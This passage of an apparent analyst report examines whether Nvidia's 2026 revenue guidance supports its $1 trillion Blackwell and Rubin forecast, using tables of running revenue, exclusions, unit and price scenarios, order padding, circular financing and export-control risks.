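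Nomura estimates that SpaceX and the newer cloud companies could together account for 55% to 60% of purchases of Nvidia's racks in 2027. Many of the newer companies have to borrow to build, and investors were demanding a yield of nearly 15% on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds in October, according to 李. Patel said such companies struggle to raise money unless a large cloud company promises to rent the finished site.

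If SpaceX or several of these companies fall behind, Nvidia could offer their racks to Microsoft, Amazon and others. Those buyers would take the racks only if they had spare powered space, which Microsoft lacked in 2026.

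## August to December 2026: sales guidance and deliveries against the forecast

On 26 August 2026, Nvidia gave its first sales forecast for the whole of its next fiscal year. The guidance covered fiscal 2028, roughly the last year of the $1 trillion forecast. Nvidia also began production shipments of Vera Rubin that month.

### From 70% to 75%

Kress said in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Nvidia expected revenue to grow by approximately 70% in fiscal 2028, which she called "a supply-constrained outlook." She expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of that fiscal year.

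Nvidia expected growth of 70%, while customers' own forecasts pointed to about 100%. At those rates, Nvidia would deliver $1.70 of equipment for every $2.00 that customers wanted, or 85% of demand. AsiaAI.FYI claimed that Nvidia could meet only 70% of demand, but it probably mistook the growth rate for the share of demand met. A 15% shortfall is no larger than the shortage of CoWoS packaging that TrendForce estimated for 2026, which weakens the case that something other than packaging is Nvidia's tightest limit.

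Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked Huang which constraint explained the gap between 70% and 100%, and James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked for a ranking. Huang gave neither, saying that everyone in the supply chain was "running flat out" and that more capacity and better yields would arrive during the year.

*Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the guidance implied fiscal 2028 revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion, while analysts had expected about $570 billion. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* predicted that even 70% would prove conservative, because Nvidia regularly beats its guidance and its suppliers might expand faster than planned.

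Huang resigned on 12 November and the board reinstated him on 22 November, so Kress presented the November results. Investors had wondered whether Nvidia would abandon its outlook of 70% revenue growth in fiscal 2028, but she raised it to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). She repeated the 75% figure at a UBS conference on 1 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return*).

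The outlook for fiscal 2028 rose by between $40 billion and $50 billion, more than the five-percentage-point increase suggests, because Nvidia's sales for fiscal 2027 had also risen. Kress credited extra supply, according to *英伟达财报电话会* (刘, 2026), a Chinese account of the call. She also said the outlook took account of data center readiness, demand, and customers' ability to raise the money. Nvidia could therefore miss the target for reasons unrelated to its suppliers.

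### The running total

Nvidia's reported revenue is a first test of the $1 trillion forecast. The fourth-quarter figure is the midpoint of Nvidia's guidance, which is given as plus or minus 3% in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | $215.9 billion |
| Fiscal 2027, first quarter | $81.5 billion | $297.4 billion |
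| Fiscal 2027, second quarter | $96.2 billion | $393.6 billion |
| Fiscal 2027, third quarter | $115.8 billion | $509.4 billion |
| Fiscal 2027, fourth quarter (guidance) | $130.0 billion | $639.4 billion |
| Fiscal 2028, at 75% growth | $741 billion | $1.38 trillion |

By late October 2026, Nvidia had taken in just over half of $1 trillion. It expects to earn more in fiscal 2028 than in the two previous years combined.

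To get there, sales would have to grow by about 18% every quarter, from $121 billion (the fourth-quarter guidance scaled down to 13 weeks) to about $233 billion. Nvidia's sales grew 18% and 20% in the second and third quarters of fiscal 2027, but its fourth-quarter guidance implies growth of only 4% once the extra week is removed.

That guidance is probably low. Nvidia's guidance for the third quarter was $108 billion, and it beat that by 7%. If it beats this guidance by 7% too, weekly sales will grow by about 12%, which is still slower than fiscal 2028 requires. Nvidia is counting on more Rubin supply and on higher prices that take effect in February 2027.

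Early deliveries of Rubin support the plan. In August Kress expected Vera Rubin to make up about 20% of data-center revenue in the third quarter. It made up 19%, and total data-center revenue was higher than expected.

### What doesn't count toward the $1 trillion

The forecast covers only Blackwell and Rubin, but the $1.38 trillion also includes other sales. The next table excludes them as far as Nvidia's disclosures allow.

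| Sales to remove | Estimated amount | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Products outside data centers | $85 billion | $1,295 billion |
| January 2028 | $75 billion | $1,220 billion |
| Hopper GPUs | $20 billion | $1,200 billion |
| CPUs sold on their own | $60 billion | $1,140 billion |

Nvidia's sales of non-data-center products were $8.2 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The estimate assumes these sales stay at this level through fiscal 2028. For fiscal 2026, it uses 10% of revenue, which was their share in that year's third quarter.

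**January 2028.** These four weeks of fiscal 2028 fall after the forecast ends, when sales should be at their highest.

VectorShift put sales of Hopper GPUs at about $2 billion in the quarter to October 2025. The $20 billion figure is a guess that allows for much higher sales earlier that year. Hopper sales hardly affect the later years. In the July 2026 quarter, for example, H200 sales to China were less than 1% of data-center revenue.

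Kress said in August that Nvidia saw demand for about $20 billion of server CPUs and expected CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. She spoke of "total server CPUs", which might include some that Nvidia sells inside racks, so subtracting $60 billion for CPUs over two years may remove too much.

The remaining $1.14 trillion still includes Rubin Ultra and the Groq-based products, because Nvidia hasn't said how much of either it expects to sell. If Rubin Ultra starts in August 2027 and takes 19% of data-center sales in its first quarter, as Vera Rubin did, then 40% in November and December, it would bring in about $96 billion by the end of 2027. That would leave $1.04 trillion for Blackwell and ordinary Rubin.

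Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, made a similar calculation on the August call. He estimated that the 70% guidance added about $200 billion to the $1 trillion and asked which products accounted for the increase. Huang talked about customers outside the big cloud companies and about rising revenue per gigawatt, but he didn't break it down by product.

Nvidia may also count more loosely than this report does, which would make the forecast easier to meet. It counted $150 billion of Blackwell shipments by late October 2025, yet its whole data-center business, including Hopper, had brought in only about $131 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026.

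### The growth Nvidia needs

The same figures show how much Nvidia would have to grow in fiscal 2028 to reach exactly $1 trillion.

| What counts | Growth needed in fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|
| All revenue | –15% |
| All data-center revenue | 5% |
| Data-center revenue through December 2027, without Hopper and separate CPUs | 36% |
| The same, without Rubin Ultra | 59% |

The third row is closest to Huang's definition if Rubin Ultra arrives late or sells slowly. It requires revenue of about $575 billion in fiscal 2028. Analysts expected $570 billion before August, which would have fallen just short, so investors had reason to doubt the forecast in the spring. At 75% growth, Nvidia would meet every requirement in the table, though the margin would be small if Rubin Ultra got off to a fast start.

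### More dollars from each gigawatt

Revenue can grow 75% without 75% more hardware. Kress said in August that Nvidia's potential revenue from a one-gigawatt data center had risen from about $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. The $40 billion includes CPUs, several kinds of networking and Groq-based systems, so customers would have to buy nearly everything from Nvidia to spend that much.

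Nvidia's data-center revenue should be about $394 billion in fiscal 2027 and, if total revenue grows 75%, about $708 billion in fiscal 2028. If all the data-center revenue came from Blackwell in fiscal 2027 and from Rubin in fiscal 2028, the new equipment would need 15.8 gigawatts of power in the first year and 17.7 in the second. Data-center revenue would rise 80%, while the power needed for new equipment would rise only 12%. The actual increase in power should be larger because Nvidia will sell both generations in both years.

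Nomura's forecasts lead to a similar result. If Nvidia gets 55% of the CoWoS wafers that Nomura expects for 2027, it would have about 990,000 wafers, 16% to 24% more than it booked for 2026. But each wafer holds a quarter fewer Rubin packages than Blackwell packages, so if Nvidia switched entirely to Rubin, it would have about 10% fewer GPUs than in 2026.

Computing power, a third measure, has grown faster than sales. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is a factor of 2.5 a year. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew by a factor of about 2.1 in the year to October. The two figures cover different companies and slightly different periods, but they suggest that buyers have been getting somewhat more computing power per dollar.

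A customer can therefore pay twice as much for a Rubin GPU as for a Blackwell one and still get a better deal. But it is hard to infer hardware from revenue, because the number of GPUs, their computing power and their price can move in different directions.

### Reaching $1 trillion with fewer chips

Revenue growth combines changes in volume and price:

**revenue growth = (1 + growth in units) × (1 + growth in revenue per unit) − 1**

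To grow revenue 75%, Nvidia needs 46% more revenue per GPU if it sells 20% more GPUs, or 94% more if it sells 10% fewer.

Excluding Hopper, CPUs sold separately and products outside data centers, Nvidia should have sold about $548 billion toward the forecast by the end of January 2027. It then needs another $452 billion by December. The number of GPUs this requires depends heavily on the price per GPU, which here includes the networking and other equipment sold with it.

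| Average revenue per GPU | GPUs needed, millions | NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 9.0 | 126,000 |
| $75,000 | 6.0 | 84,000 |
| $100,000 | 4.5 | 63,000 |
| $125,000 | 3.6 | 50,000 |

At Blackwell's implied price of $50,000, Nvidia would need to ship far more than the 75,000 racks Nomura expects in 2027. At $100,000, it would need to ship 63,000.

The same rack forecast is harder to reconcile with 75% growth. At $100,000 per GPU, 75,000 racks would bring in $540 billion, which is $168 billion less than the data-center revenue the guidance implies. Separate CPUs might supply $40 billion of the difference. Unless Nomura's count is too low, Nvidia would need the rest from smaller systems, Groq-based products and higher prices.

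Some of the price increase will only cover Nvidia's costs. Kress said in August that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were "headed even higher into next year." Shilov also linked the new prices for fiscal 2028 to rising costs. If Nvidia adds $10,000 to the price of each GPU to pay for memory, revenue from Nomura's 75,000 racks will rise by $54 billion, with no increase in the number of chips.

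Nvidia expects the increase in costs to lower its gross margin from 75% in mid-2026 to 71–72% in the fourth quarter and 72–73% in fiscal 2028. At a 72.5% margin, fiscal 2028 revenue of $741 billion would mean product costs of about $204 billion, up 84% from about $111 billion in fiscal 2027. Revenue would grow by 75%.

### Do customers order more than they need?

Kress's account depends on customers wanting more than Nvidia can make. The opposing view is that a lack of demand or financing will limit sales before supply does, partly because customers exaggerate their needs in a shortage.

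A cloud company that needs 85 racks and expects Nvidia to fill only 85% of each order has an incentive to ask for 100. If every customer did this, real demand growth of 70% would look to Nvidia like growth of 100%. Exaggeration of this size would explain the whole shortage Kress described. Customers can also reserve chips from two suppliers for the same building and later cancel one order.

Rental prices are a useful check on whether demand is real, because padding orders for new GPUs doesn't increase use of the old ones. Kress said in November that some customers had renewed long-term Hopper rentals at up to twice the original price, according to 刘. Rents for the B300, the GPU in Blackwell Ultra, had risen more than 60% since its launch. Nvidia chose these examples, and only a few contracts may have doubled in price. Still, rising rents for Hopper, which was introduced in 2022, are hard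 to explain without a real shortage.

Nvidia has also given customers less reason to pad their orders. It charges all customers the same price and gives priority to those with sites and money ready, so a company can't move up the queue just by ordering more. Nvidia's ability to raise prices is further evidence of demand, since a supplier running out of buyers would normally have to cut prices.

### Buyers that depend on Nvidia's support

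Critics also say that Nvidia is paying for some of its own demand through circular financing. It invests in an AI company or guarantees the company's obligations, and the company then buys or rents Nvidia's equipment.

By August, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs. Gerut reported that Nvidia could owe up to $108.5 billion under guarantees, most of it for an Ohio campus where OpenAI will use Nvidia's systems. That maximum had reached $118 billion by November. Nvidia had also promised credit support for nearly two gigawatts of equipment for another lab, which it didn't name.

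Nvidia promises newer cloud companies that it will pay for part of a data center's capacity if nobody else rents it. This makes lenders more willing to finance the building, and Nvidia gets a share of rental income above a set level. Kress stressed that independent lenders still judged each project and that Nvidia wasn't making the loans.

She expected labs that rely on Nvidia's finances to provide about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. At 75% growth, that is about $185 billion. The major labs should account for about 15% of data-center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). The two groups may not be the same, but Nvidia's dependence on such customers seems to be growing.

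The next table tests how much demand Nvidia could lose. It starts with customers' forecasts of 100% growth.

| Demand in fiscal 2028 | Amount | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| All of customers' forecasts | $847 billion | 100% |
| Without exaggerated orders | $720 billion | 70% |
| Without labs that Nvidia supports | $662 billion | 56% |
| Without either | $535 billion | 26% |

If Rubin Ultra counts toward the $1 trillion forecast, Nvidia needs about $575 billion to meet it. It could lose all the supported labs or all the exaggerated orders and still get there, but not both. If Rubin Ultra starts quickly and doesn't count, Nvidia needs about $673 billion, and losing the labs alone would make it miss. Either loss alone would put the 75% guidance out of reach.

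Kress disagreed with the circular-financing criticism. She argued that the labs' technology and customer growth justified the support and that Nvidia could move the equipment to other users if a lab failed. Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026) reported that Huang also dismissed the concern and said he regretted only that he "didn't invest more and sooner".

Moving the equipment would work well if one lab got into trouble while others were still short of GPUs. But if demand for AI fell generally, the other users would have spare GPUs too, and Nvidia would face claims on its guarantees while its sales were falling.

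### The $2.5 trillion backlog

In November, Kress pointed to a $2.5 trillion backlog in the cloud industry, up from $2 trillion three months earlier. This backlog is work that customers have contracted for from cloud companies but not yet received. The cloud companies will earn the revenue over several years and spend only part of it on Nvidia's equipment.

It's good evidence that cloud companies have a reason to keep building, but it doesn't fully resolve the critics' concerns, because some of the largest contracts probably come from the same AI labs whose finances are in question. A lab's sales to its own customers are more useful evidence. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October, according to 刘.

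### The autumn fall in AI shares

The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026 (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow construction.

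Share prices affect Nvidia's sales mainly through customers who need outside funding. The largest cloud companies can pay for much of their equipment from profits. In August, Kress expected the five largest to raise their capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. Amazon plans to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

Newer cloud companies depend much more on investors. Together with industrial and other business customers, they bought $47.5 billion of data-center equipment in the third quarter, compared with $60.1 billion for the large cloud companies. The group's purchases had almost tripled in a year, so Nvidia's fastest growth comes from the customers most exposed to a market fall.

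In August, Nvidia announced partnerships with six investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for AI labs' data centers. But the firms have to find willing investors, and a long market slump would make that harder.

Kress repeated the 75% guidance after most of the fall. That shows Nvidia hadn't yet seen enough cancellations to change its plans, but it is weak evidence about late 2027. Customers who fail to raise money in early 2027 may still take racks they have already financed and cut later orders.

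### Export controls

Tighter US controls on China would have little direct effect on the guidance, because Nvidia already assumes no sales of data-center processors there. On 1 December Kress said demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls.

Controls on other countries would matter more. Nvidia's sales to government-backed AI projects, mostly through regional cloud companies, more than tripled in the year to July. In December, US lawmakers were asking whether Chinese companies had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips. If some buyers outside China have been acting for Chinese users, stricter enforcement could end their orders, though Nvidia could probably find other buyers while chips are scarce.
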